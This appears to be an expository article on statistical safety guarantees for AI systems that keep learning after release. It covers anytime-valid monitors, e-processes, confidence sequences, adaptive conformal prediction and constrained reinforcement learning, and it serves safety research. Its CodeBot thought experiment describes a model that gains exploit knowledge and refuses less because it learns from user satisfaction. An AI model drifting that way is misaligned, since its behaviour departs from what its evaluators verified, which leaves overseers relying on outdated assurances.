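# Anytime and on-average safety guarantees for AI systems that keep learning

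## What the guarantees say and the mathematics behind them

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical statement that some kind of failure is rare, or that it will never happen except with a small stated probability. Engineers usually obtain one by testing the finished system or by proving something about the procedure that produced it. Both are harder when the system keeps learning after release, because what they tested or analyzed keeps changing. Guarantees for learning systems differ mainly in when they hold and what they bound. A guarantee may hold at the end of training, on average, at any single moment, or at all moments together. It may bound the chance that one action goes wrong, the average failure rate so far, or the total harm over the system's life.

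### Why a test of a snapshot expires

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life of a large language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developer stops changing the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. Conversations with users don't change the weights, so an evaluator's report stays accurate until the developer releases and tests a new version. A model that recalls a user's name or looks up a document is still frozen, because it only has extra text to read, which someone can delete, and its weights are the same.

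With continual learning, a model keeps changing after release. The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Security researchers then discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gains knowledge about exploiting them that it lacked during testing. Other users, most of them with honest purposes, object when it refuses, and because it learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less. After six months, the testers' report no longer describes the model in use, although nobody attacked the model or decided to change it.

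CodeBot is a thought experiment, but a weak form of the effect already occurs. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan notes that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can weaken a language model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Chan gives two reasons why repeating the evaluation whenever the model changes is not a straightforward remedy: current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and a model given the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them. Even if tests were free and no model could adapt to them, anyone who tested repeatedly and was ready to act on any single result would eventually act on a misleading one.

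### Four kinds of guarantee

Let X_t equal 1 if the system fails at time t and 0 otherwise, where t may count answers, days or updates. Let δ and ε be small numbers, such as 0.01. Let r(M) be the failure rate of a finished model M on the kind of input its users will give it.

| Guarantee | In symbols | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-training | P(r(M) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ | Any number of failures while M was learning, or after its next update |
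| On-average | E[(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n] ≤ ε | A burst of failures, or a few runs that fail throughout |
| Per-time | P(failure at t) ≤ δ, for each t | Near-certain failure at some time in a long life |
| Anytime | P(failure at any t) ≤ δ | Failure in a fraction δ of all runs |

The last two rows differ only in where the words "for each t" appear. In a per-time guarantee, they come outside the probability, so the risk of failure at any time chosen in advance is at most δ. In an anytime guarantee, they come inside, so the risk of even one failure over the whole history is at most δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies this placement as the key difference between an ordinary confidence interval and its anytime counterpart. An anytime guarantee implies the per-time guarantee with the same δ, which in turn implies that the expected share of failures is at most δ, but neither converse holds.

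On-average guarantees are the least informative about how failures are distributed. A failure rate of 1 per cent over a hundred days can mean one bad answer in every hundred, spread evenly, or 99 perfect days and one day on which every answer is wrong. An expected failure rate also averages over possible runs, so it is again 1 per cent if one hospital in a hundred receives a model that always fails and the other 99 receive a perfect one.

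Under a per-time guarantee, risk can accumulate across steps. If each step carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, failure is practically certain. Without independence, the same per-time bound over 1,000 steps allows the chance of at least one failure to be as low as 0.1 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same runs, or as high as 100 per cent, if every run fails exactly once and the failures are spread evenly across the steps.

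One way to stop the accumulation is to shrink the permitted risk at each step. Suppose the risk at step n is at most 0.01/[n(n+1)]. Since 1/[n(n+1)] equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), everything but the first term cancels in the sum, and the risks add up to at most 0.01 over an infinite future. The chance that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, so this gives an anytime guarantee of 1 per cent without assuming independence. However, the limits on later steps become very strict. Step 10 may carry a risk of about 0.009 per cent, and step 1,000 a risk of about one in a hundred million. Designers of self-modifying agents similarly divide an error budget, a total probability of error fixed in advance, over successive updates.

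Each designer defines "failure" in these formulas, and what the guarantee means depends heavily on that definition. An anytime guarantee about single answers means that, with probability 1 − δ, the system never gives a bad one. An anytime guarantee about the running average allows bad answers indefinitely, provided that their share stays below the limit at every moment. The guarantee may also apply to a monitor instead of the model, in which case it could mean that, with 95 per cent probability, the monitor never raises a false alarm. The statistics of repeated testing provides this last form most directly.

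### Why repeated looks ruin an ordinary test

An ordinary statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim the tester tries to refute, such as "the failure rate is at most 1 per cent". The tester collects a sample of a size chosen in advance and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is 5 per cent or less. If the null hypothesis is true, this rule produces a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time. This is a per-time guarantee because it applies only to the sample size chosen in advance.

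Trouble starts when the tester looks at the data as they arrive and stops at the first significant result. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the consequences for a trial of two equally good treatments, with a 5 per cent test at each of several equally spaced looks:

| Looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
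| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The figures rise more slowly than they would for independent tests, because successive looks share most of their data, but they still approach 100 per cent. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain why in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. For each fixed sample size n, the p-value falls to 5 per cent or below with probability at most 5 per cent. But a tester who stops the first time this happens has let the data choose the sample size, and for most standard tests it will always happen eventually if the tester keeps collecting data. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice has remained common, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and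 colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Medical statisticians long ago addressed this problem by requiring a stricter significance level at every look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with bringing this method to clinicians. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each restores an overall false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Pocock gives nearly the same figure for ten looks, and 1.58 per cent for five. He applied the five-look threshold to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, the p-value was below 5 per cent but not below 1.58 per cent, so he called the apparent superiority of one combination "interesting but inconclusive".

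The repair requires the tester to decide in advance how many looks there will be. That suits a clinical trial but not a model that serves users for years and changes throughout, because there is no last look. The threshold that Pocock's method requires also keeps falling as the planned number of looks grows.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The solution is to measure evidence by the money won in bets against the null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues describe this as a game in which a player called Skeptic starts with one unit of money. Before each observation, she buys tickets whose payoff depends on that observation. If the null hypothesis is true, a ticket that costs 1 has an expected payoff of at most 1, so the price is fair or worse than fair. Payoffs are never negative, so she cannot go into debt. She reinvests all her money after each round, so her wealth after t rounds is the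 product of the payoffs per ticket so far.

If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. If a bettor grows rich anyway, either she was lucky or the null hypothesis is false, and the richer she gets, the less plausible luck becomes. She may use everything that has happened so far to choose each bet, as long as she places it before the outcome is known.

Probability theory has names for such wealth. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the whole past, equals its present value; for a supermartingale the expected next value is at most the present one. Skeptic's wealth under the null hypothesis is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. A more general object is the e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence E_t that satisfies

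E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ, whenever the null hypothesis is true.

A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what the observer has seen so far, such as "after 500 answers", "at the first sign of trouble" or "when the budget runs out". The value of an e-process at any stopping time is an e-value. Every fair betting strategy yields an e-process, but some e-processes are not the wealth of a single strategy. When the null hypothesis covers many possible distributions, Skeptic can play a separate game against each of them and report only her smallest wealth across the games. Ramdas and colleagues note that this sometimes gives useful evidence when no single game could.

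### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville formulated the test martingale, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, in his doctoral thesis of 1939, which the bibliography *Ville publications* (2009) lists under the title *Etude critique de la notion de collectif*. He also proved the theorem on which most anytime guarantees rest. If W is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, then for any α between 0 and 1

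P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at fair odds has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding twenty units, no matter how long she plays or what strategy she uses.

The proof has the gambler stop as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or at round n if it has not reached it by then. Stopping means placing no further bets, which is a permitted strategy, so her expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let p_n be the probability that she reaches 1/α by round n. If she reaches it, she ends with at least 1/α, and otherwise with at least 0, so her expected final wealth is at least p_n × (1/α). Since it is also at most 1, p_n is at most α. This is true for every n, and letting n grow without limit gives the theorem.

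The argument doesn't depend on how often anyone looks at the data, so a rule that rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 20 has an anytime false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. A p-value starts afresh at every look because earlier disappointing looks don't change the threshold, whereas wealth carries losses forward, so a gambler who has lost half her money must double what remains to get back to where she began. Ramdas and Wang also prove a converse: every test with an anytime bound on false positives amounts to comparing some e-process with a threshold.

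### A monitor worked by hand

Suppose a company wants an alarm that rings if a deployed model fails on more than 1 per cent of its answers. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. After each answer, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

1 + 4 × (X_t − 0.01),

where the number 4 is the stake. A failure multiplies the wealth by 1 + 4 × 0.99 = 4.96. A success multiplies it by 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96. At a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1, so the wealth is a supermartingale under the null. The alarm rings at 20.

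If the first two answers are both failures, the wealth reaches 24.6 and the alarm goes off at once. Two failures anywhere in the first seven answers are also enough, since 24.6 × 0.96⁵ is just over the threshold of 20, as are three in the first 47 or four in the first 87. If the model fails at most 1 per cent of the time, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the alarm will ever go off to 5 per cent.

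Now let the true failure rate be 5 per cent. Wealth grows by multiplication, so the natural measure of speed is the average change in its logarithm per answer:

0.05 × ln 4.96 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.0413.

Dividing the logarithm of the alarm threshold, ln 20 ≈ 3.00, by the growth rate of 0.0413 per answer gives about 73 answers. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for likelihood-ratio bets, in which the expected time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 therefore cuts the permitted false-alarm probability from 5 to 1 per cent, but increases the expected time only from about 73 answers to about 112.

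The figure of 73 is an approximation that slightly understates the average wait, which is nearer 87. This is because wealth can cross 20 only on a failure, which multiplies it almost fivefold, so it lands somewhere between 20 and 99. Ramdas and colleagues call this overshoot and identify it as the main source of slack in Ville's inequality. Here it also lowers the actual chance of a false alarm to about 3 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent.

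The stake is 4 because that almost exactly matches the fastest-growing bet. Ramdas and colleagues show that when the alternative is a single known distribution, this bet multiplies wealth by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. With a failure rate of 5 per cent under the alternative and 1 per cent under the null, wealth is multiplied by 5 after a failure and by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 after a success. Larger stakes are allowed, up to 100, but at 100 a single success would reduce the wealth to zero, and no later run of failures could restore it.

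A stake tuned to one alternative can be poor against another. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the permitted level, the stake of 4 changes the logarithm of the wealth by an average of −0.008 per answer, so the wealth drifts downwards and the alarm will probably never ring. The break-even failure rate is about 2.5 per cent. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not missed ones. A stake near 1 would catch the 2 per cent rate, but only after about 765 answers. The usual remedy is to divide the initial unit among several stakes and add up the results, which is valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. If half the unit goes on the stake of 4, that half must grow 40-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which delays the alarm by about 17 answers at a 5 per cent failure rate.

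The calculation applies to a system that learns because it does not assume a fixed model. The weights may change after every answer, as long as the chance of failure on the next answer, given everything so far, is at most 1 per cent. If the stake is constant, the bound also holds under a weaker null hypothesis, in which single answers may carry a higher risk but the running average of these chances never exceeds 1 per cent. The expected multipliers then average at most 1 at every point, so their product is also at most 1, and the wealth never exceeds a test martingale.

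A model that starts well and deteriorates later is harder to detect. A hundred successes in a row shrink the wealth to 0.017, and it then takes five failures in a row to raise it to 20. Monitors designed for such changes restart the betting repeatedly. Engineers usually rate them by average run length, the mean time to a false alarm.

### Confidence sequences

An alarm gives a yes or a no. Often people want an estimate of the failure rate with a margin of error, and want to consult it whenever they like. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval covers the true value with probability 95 per cent at one sample size fixed in advance, and someone who watches it for long enough will see it miss. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

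P(the true value lies in C_t for all t) ≥ 1 − α.

The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling in 1967. Robbins and his collaborators also developed "tests of power one", which are certain to eventually reject a false null hypothesis but may run forever if it is true. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017.

To build a confidence sequence from betting, we run a separate game against every candidate value of the failure rate. The confidence set at time t contains the candidates against which the wealth has not yet reached 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in the game against the true value has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α, so the true value stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − α.

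Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, built such sequences under weak assumptions about the data. For independent observations whose fluctuations are no wilder than those of a normal distribution with variance 1, one of their formulas is

sample mean ± 1.7 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t].

The interval shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t, the rate of an ordinary interval. The extra term ln ln(2t) allows for an unlimited number of looks at the data. It grows very slowly, from about 1.7 at a hundred observations to about 2.3 at ten thousand.

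Howard and colleagues also allow the estimated quantity to change over time, which matters for a learning model. Their confidence sequence then tracks the running average of the expected outcome at each step. If a model fails on 0.5 per cent of its first 10,000 answers and then, after a bad update, on 5 per cent of the next 500, its average failure rate is about 0.7 per cent. A confidence sequence could correctly cover the running average at every step even though the current model fails ten times as often as the old one.

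### What anytime validity costs

One drawback of the anytime guarantee is a wider interval. At ten thousand observations and α = 0.05, the formula above gives a margin of about 0.042, compared with 0.020 for the ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues recommend that formula only where simplicity is vital. They also give a tighter construction, which requires numerical computation and stays within twice the ordinary width while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. Widths shrink roughly as 1/√t, so an interval twice as wide needs about four times the data to reach the same precision. Even with the tighter construction, the extra data can be a real burden for anyone who must wait for rare failures.

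For a yes-or-no decision, however, a sequential test can need less data than a fixed-sample test. Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin is fair against the alternative that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, with both kinds of error held to 5 per cent. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 flips. A sequential test in the style of Abraham Wald, who founded the field in the 1940s, multiplies likelihood ratios flip by flip, rejects fairness when the product reaches 20 and accepts it when the product falls to 0.05. In their simulations, it needed about 139 flips on average when the coin was biased and 138 when it was fair. It also needs fewer flips when the coin is more biased towards heads. When the coin landed heads 65 per cent of the time, the sequential test took 76 flips on average, while the fixed test would still have used all 280.

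The sequential test saves flips on average by stopping early when the evidence is clear, but some runs go well past 280 flips. A tester who collects exactly 280 flips and looks only once does better with the fixed test, which rejects fairness at 154 heads. The product of likelihood ratios needs 162 heads to reach 20 after 280 flips. A safety monitor also gets only part of Wald's saving, because his rule lets the tester stop on accepting the null hypothesis. The monitor of a model that is still learning has to keep testing after favorable results, since the next update may change the failure rate.

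## Prediction sets that are right on average over time

The monitors just described do not change the model's outputs. Another way to cope with a changing model or a changing world is to attach a margin of error to each prediction and widen it after misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to do this by adjusting a single number. Their method is a clear example of an on-average guarantee. Its long-run error rate approaches the chosen target on any data, but it guarantees almost nothing about any particular prediction.

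### Prediction sets and misses

A prediction set is a set of possible answers that should contain the true one. It might be an interval for tomorrow's electricity demand or a short list of labels for a photograph. The set misses if the true answer falls outside it, and the miscoverage rate is how often it misses. The permitted miscoverage rate is α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90 per cent coverage.

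Ordinary conformal prediction builds such sets around any model. The user holds back some data, the calibration set, and gives each example in it a score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score would fall within roughly the lowest 90 per cent of the calibration scores. If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the others, so the set covers the truth with a probability of about 90 per cent. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be wide. Exchangeability fails if the data drift over time or the model changes between calibration and use.

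### Why the average comes out right on any data

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed α in this construction with a working level α_t, which it updates after every answer:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target miss rate of one in ten.

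If the working level α_t falls below 0, the method outputs the set of all possible answers, which cannot miss, so the level rises. If α_t goes above 1, the method outputs the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Now add up the updates from step 1 to step T. All the intermediate levels cancel, leaving only the first and the last:

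(misses up to T)/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The numerator on the right is bounded and the denominator grows with T, so the miss rate tends to α. The argument uses no probability distribution, so it holds even if an adversary who knows the method picks the data.

With α₁ = 0.1, Gibbs and Candès's bound is (0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005T), or 181/T. This allows the miss rate to deviate from its target by about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. Most of this allowance is for too few misses. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives the bound for too many misses, which is 21/T with these settings, or 2.1 points after 1,000 steps. At that point, the method may have missed anywhere from 0 to 12.1 per cent of the answers.

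The bound holds with certainty for all T simultaneously, so in this respect it is stronger than an anytime guarantee that may fail with probability δ. Its weakness is that it bounds only a running average.

The proof depends on allowing infinite prediction sets. *SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for filling gaps in time series, restates the bound for a variant that keeps α_t between ε and 1 − ε. According to this bound, coverage over the 2,184 hours of a 91-day gap can differ from the target by at most 4.6 percentage points. But once α_t hits a limit, the updates no longer add up as the proof requires. If all the sets are finite, an adversary can place every answer outside them, and the miss rate stays at 100 per cent however long the method runs. On real data, the coverage measured in *SPLICE* was much closer to the target than the stated bound requires.

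Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock volatility, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. With α fixed, coverage strayed far from 90 per cent, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined. They also replayed the US election night of 2020, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply around time zone changes, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90 per cent.

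In both tests, the method received the true answer after every prediction. Many deployed systems receive it late or never. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder case, where the learner sees the true answer only when it declines to predict. It therefore has to limit how often it declines as well as how often its prediction sets miss the true answer.

### What a correct average permits

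A predictor can miss exactly one answer in ten on any data without learning anything from it. It only has to output the set of all possible answers nine times, then the empty set once, and repeat this forever. Its count of misses never differs from the target by more than 0.9, whereas the bound for adaptive conformal inference with the settings above is 181. Judged by long-run coverage alone, this useless predictor has a guarantee about 200 times tighter. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes a trivial predictor of this kind and calls coverage alone "a meaningless metric".

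Practical methods can reach their coverage target partly by giving infinitely wide intervals, which contain any price. Liu and colleagues tested DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès that combines several step sizes, on American Express share prices with a target of 95 per cent. Its intervals contained 95.6 per cent of the prices, but at least a tenth of them were infinitely wide. Liu and colleagues' own method covered 93.2 per cent without infinite intervals and never missed more than four days in a row. An earlier method based on betting covered 92.0 per cent and once missed 15 days in a row.

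Runs of misses matter because errors may cluster where they do most harm. Over a window of w steps, the same cancellation gives an excess miss rate equal to the fall in the working level divided by γw. For a day of hourly predictions γw is only 0.12, so the formula gives almost no protection. Starting from a working level of 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the level drops below 0 and forces an infinite set. The run can be longer after an easy spell. If 1,800 hits in a row lift the level from 0.1 to 1, it takes more than 220 consecutive misses to fall below 0, yet the miss rate over all of these roughly 2,020 steps is still only 11 per cent.

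In *Local Matters*, Sanchela and Anand (2026) describe a neural network for wind power forecasting whose intervals covered 90.2 per cent of outcomes over 1,000 steps, but only 54.7 per cent in 24-hour windows that they picked to illustrate the problem. Such local errors matter because grid operators plan by the day. The network did not use adaptive conformal inference, but they find that this method can also have large local errors after abrupt shifts.

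### The defence, and some repairs

The main argument for an average guarantee is that no method can guarantee more without assumptions. Fang proves this for bounded prediction sets. A predictor must choose its set before the answer arrives, and if the world can change arbitrarily in between, the answer can fall outside any bounded set. No method can therefore keep the miss probability below α at every step, even with high probability. An average guarantee can still hold after such a failure. A guarantee that holds for any sequence of events is valuable for a system that keeps learning, because nobody can describe its future behaviour in advance. If an update makes the model worse, the sets widen.

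*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive conformal intervals to the scores of AI agents, where every new release breaks exchangeability. After a release of the coding tool Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35 per cent within six hours and settled again over 48 hours. In quiet periods, they were 8 per cent wider than ordinary conformal intervals.

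Several fixes aim to restore coverage faster after a shift. Sanchela and Anand weight past errors by how far recent coverage has strayed from the target, so that repeated misses trigger a stronger correction. This improved local coverage on nine energy datasets. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the model's past predictions as new data arrive. In the paper's simulations, this method kept coverage over the latest 250 steps near the target after a sudden shift, while the other methods had trouble keeping it there.

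Fang's repair addresses the underlying probability of a miss, which a user may care about but nobody observes. The bound for adaptive conformal inference covers only the misses that happened. Fang adds a margin from a confidence sequence and a fixed buffer to the count of misses, and uses the inflated count in the update. With probability 1 − δ, the running average of the true miss probabilities then stays at or below α at every step, including the earliest. But the prediction sets are infinite at the start, until the permitted number of misses outgrows the margin. A version that bounds the average over recent steps needs long windows before its sets become informative.

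### Counting the gap at every step

Shorter windows would not expose the predictor with nine infinite sets and one empty one, because it is exactly right over every ten steps. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a different yardstick. Regret, in general, measures how much worse a learner did than some comparison strategy, summed over time. Their comparison is a predictor with exactly the right coverage at every step:

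regret = Σ E|P(truth in the set at step t, given the past) − (1 − α)|.

Long-run coverage lets steps that cover too much offset steps that cover too little. Regret sums the absolute gaps in coverage, so they cannot cancel. The predictor that gives nine infinite sets and one empty set every ten steps has a gap of 0.1 for each infinite set and 0.9 for the empty one. These gaps total 1.8 per cycle, so its regret grows as 0.18T. Liang and colleagues prove that regret growing more slowly than T implies correct long-run coverage, but a method with perfect long-run coverage can still have a regret of at least αT.

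They also give a method, DriftOCP, that keeps this regret low. It works in rounds, each three times as long as the last. It holds its threshold fixed during a round, then re-estimates it from that round's data. If coverage during a round strays further from the target than chance can explain, the method restarts with short rounds. With N abrupt changes in T steps, its regret grows as √((N+1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method of its kind can do better in the worst case. The distribution of the observations may change, but the observations must be independent. A model that learns from its users may well violate this condition, since its answers influence what the users do next.

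### The cost of enforcing long-run coverage

A method that protects against every possible data sequence might sacrifice some accuracy when the data turn out to be well behaved. Gibbs and Candès's analysis provides limited evidence of this. In a simplified model with no drift and ideal scores, their bound still allows a typical gap of 5 percentage points between the miss probability and the 10 per cent target, because the working level moves after every answer even when it is already right.

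Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this cost is unavoidable. They consider all methods that satisfy

|(misses up to T)/T − α| ≤ κT^(−β) for every T, on every data sequence,

where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how tight the constraint is. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1. They then suppose that the data are in fact independent draws from one unchanging distribution, with continuously distributed scores. They compare each method with an oracle, a predictor whose coverage is exactly 1 − α at every step, and count the steps at which only one of the two sets contains the truth. Their theorem is that the expected number of disagreements, in the worst case over such distributions, grows at least as fast as

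T^max(1/2, β),

and that one method attains this rate.

The growth rate of disagreements with the oracle has a phase transition at β = 1/2. Any method must learn the distribution from data, which alone causes about √T disagreements, so a constraint with β up to 1/2 doesn't worsen the rate. Above 1/2, the constraint determines the rate. At β = 1, disagreements grow in proportion to T, so the method never converges to the oracle.

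Even an oracle's misses fluctuate like coin flips. With α = 0.1, the number of misses after 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 10,000) = 30. If κ = 0.5, a constraint with β = 0.3 allows a deviation of 315 misses, which an oracle will practically never reach. With β = 0.7 it allows only 8, so a method must repeatedly override good sets.

The method that attains the best rate uses ordinary conformal sets unless one more miss or hit would break the constraint. It then outputs the infinite set to prevent a miss or the empty set to prevent a hit, the same two sets the trivial predictor uses. Adaptive conformal inference can satisfy the same constraint with shrinking step sizes, but Gui and colleagues show that its disagreements then grow as T^((1+β)/2), for example T^0.75 instead of T^0.5 when β = 0.5. Their simulations, with 500 runs of 250,000 steps, agree with these rates. The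 theorem gives only orders of growth, and the constants depend on κ, so a loose constraint may add few disagreements over a realistic lifetime even when β is above 1/2.

### Guarantees at every moment, for stable data

If the data are stable, anytime-valid conformal risk control can give a much stronger guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below α at all times. Risk here means the expected loss, such as the miss rate or the share of a tumour that a scan-reading model overlooks.

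*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses betting to keep the risk at or below α at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. The system has one adjustable cutoff, and a more cautious cutoff never has a higher risk. For each candidate cutoff, the method bets against the null hypothesis that the risk is at least α. Wealth starts at 1, and each labelled example multiplies it by 1 + λ(α − loss), where λ is a stake chosen before the example is seen. The system starts at the most cautious cutoff, which has no risk, and relaxes only past cutoffs whose wealth has reached 1/δ. For the risk to exceed α, the system would have to pass the borderline cutoff, where the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth there ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Because the cutoffs are ordered, applying the inequality at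 this one cutoff is enough.

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and losses of 0 or 1, the largest permitted stake multiplies the wealth by 1.11 after each correct example and reduces it to zero after an error. The system therefore needs at least 29 correct examples before it can relax at all.

Labels cost money, so Xu and colleagues let the system choose which examples to have labelled. It requests each label with a probability that depends on the input, and divides the observed loss by that probability to keep the bet fair. The best policy requests more labels where the loss is harder to predict. A model's prediction of the loss can speed up the betting further, and a bad prediction slows it without invalidating the guarantee. They tested this in simulations with 2,500 labels per trial and on the ImageNet image collection with 3,000, allowing labels for 30 per cent of the examples. For the same number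 of labels, the targeted policies reached less cautious cutoffs than labelling everything or choosing at random. Fewer than 5 per cent of trials had any violation. One use they suggest is setting the cutoff of a safety filter for a language model. The bound would then apply to harmful answers as a share of all answers, which is weaker than a bound on their share of released answers.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, replace the bets with a formula. They choose the smallest sets whose miss rate on the n calibration examples so far is at most α minus a safety margin. Standard conformal prediction uses a tiny margin that is enough only on average over possible calibration sets. With 500 examples and α = 0.1, there is a 48 per cent chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10 per cent. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formulas for stronger guarantees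 give these margins:

| Calibration examples | Per-time margin | Anytime margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

With the anytime margin, the first 52 sets are uninformative because the margin is larger than α. After that, the margin shrinks at the rate √(log log n / n). Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin fixed in advance can shrink faster and remain valid at all times, because random fluctuations would exceed it infinitely often. A method with the per-time margin is therefore certain to exceed the target at some point if it runs forever. On ImageNet, slightly more calibration examples were enough to bring the anytime sets down to the size of the others.

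Both methods assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the underlying model stays the same while the cutoff moves. Hultberg and colleagues can allow for a shift if the user knows how much more or less likely each case has become, but Fang points out that users rarely know this. Hultberg and colleagues leave online updates of the model to future work. Conformal test martingales can signal that exchangeability has failed, but they don't restore the guarantee. A developer could recalibrate from scratch after every update, but each new version would have its own chance δ of failure unless the developer divided a single error budget among all the versions.

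## An agent with a spending limit: in expectation or at every moment

A safety guarantee for an agent is often a spending limit on, for example, the fuel or money it uses or the damage it causes. As with the miss rates of prediction sets, a limit on the average is much weaker than a limit that holds at every moment.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each action and sets a budget B for the total cost. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car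 driving between two cities as fast as possible. The cost of a road is the fuel the car burns on it, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a refuelling stop has a negative cost.

### Three ways to write the limit

Let c_t be the cost at step t and H the number of steps in an episode (one complete run of the task).

| Constraint | In symbols | For the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ B | It uses at most one tankful per trip on average |
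| Chance | P(c₁ + … + c_H > B) ≤ δ | It uses more than a tankful on at most a fraction δ of trips |
| Anytime | P(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t ≤ H) = 1 | It never runs dry |

McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint is stricter than most anytime guarantees because it sets the permitted probability of failure to zero. It also applies to the running total after every step, which matters when costs can be negative. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a station, where it would take on 30. Its net fuel use would be only 30 litres, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

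Most research uses the expectation constraint, which, like any on-average guarantee, allows rare but large failures. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example in which a policy meets an average budget of 25 even though one episode in ten costs 100.

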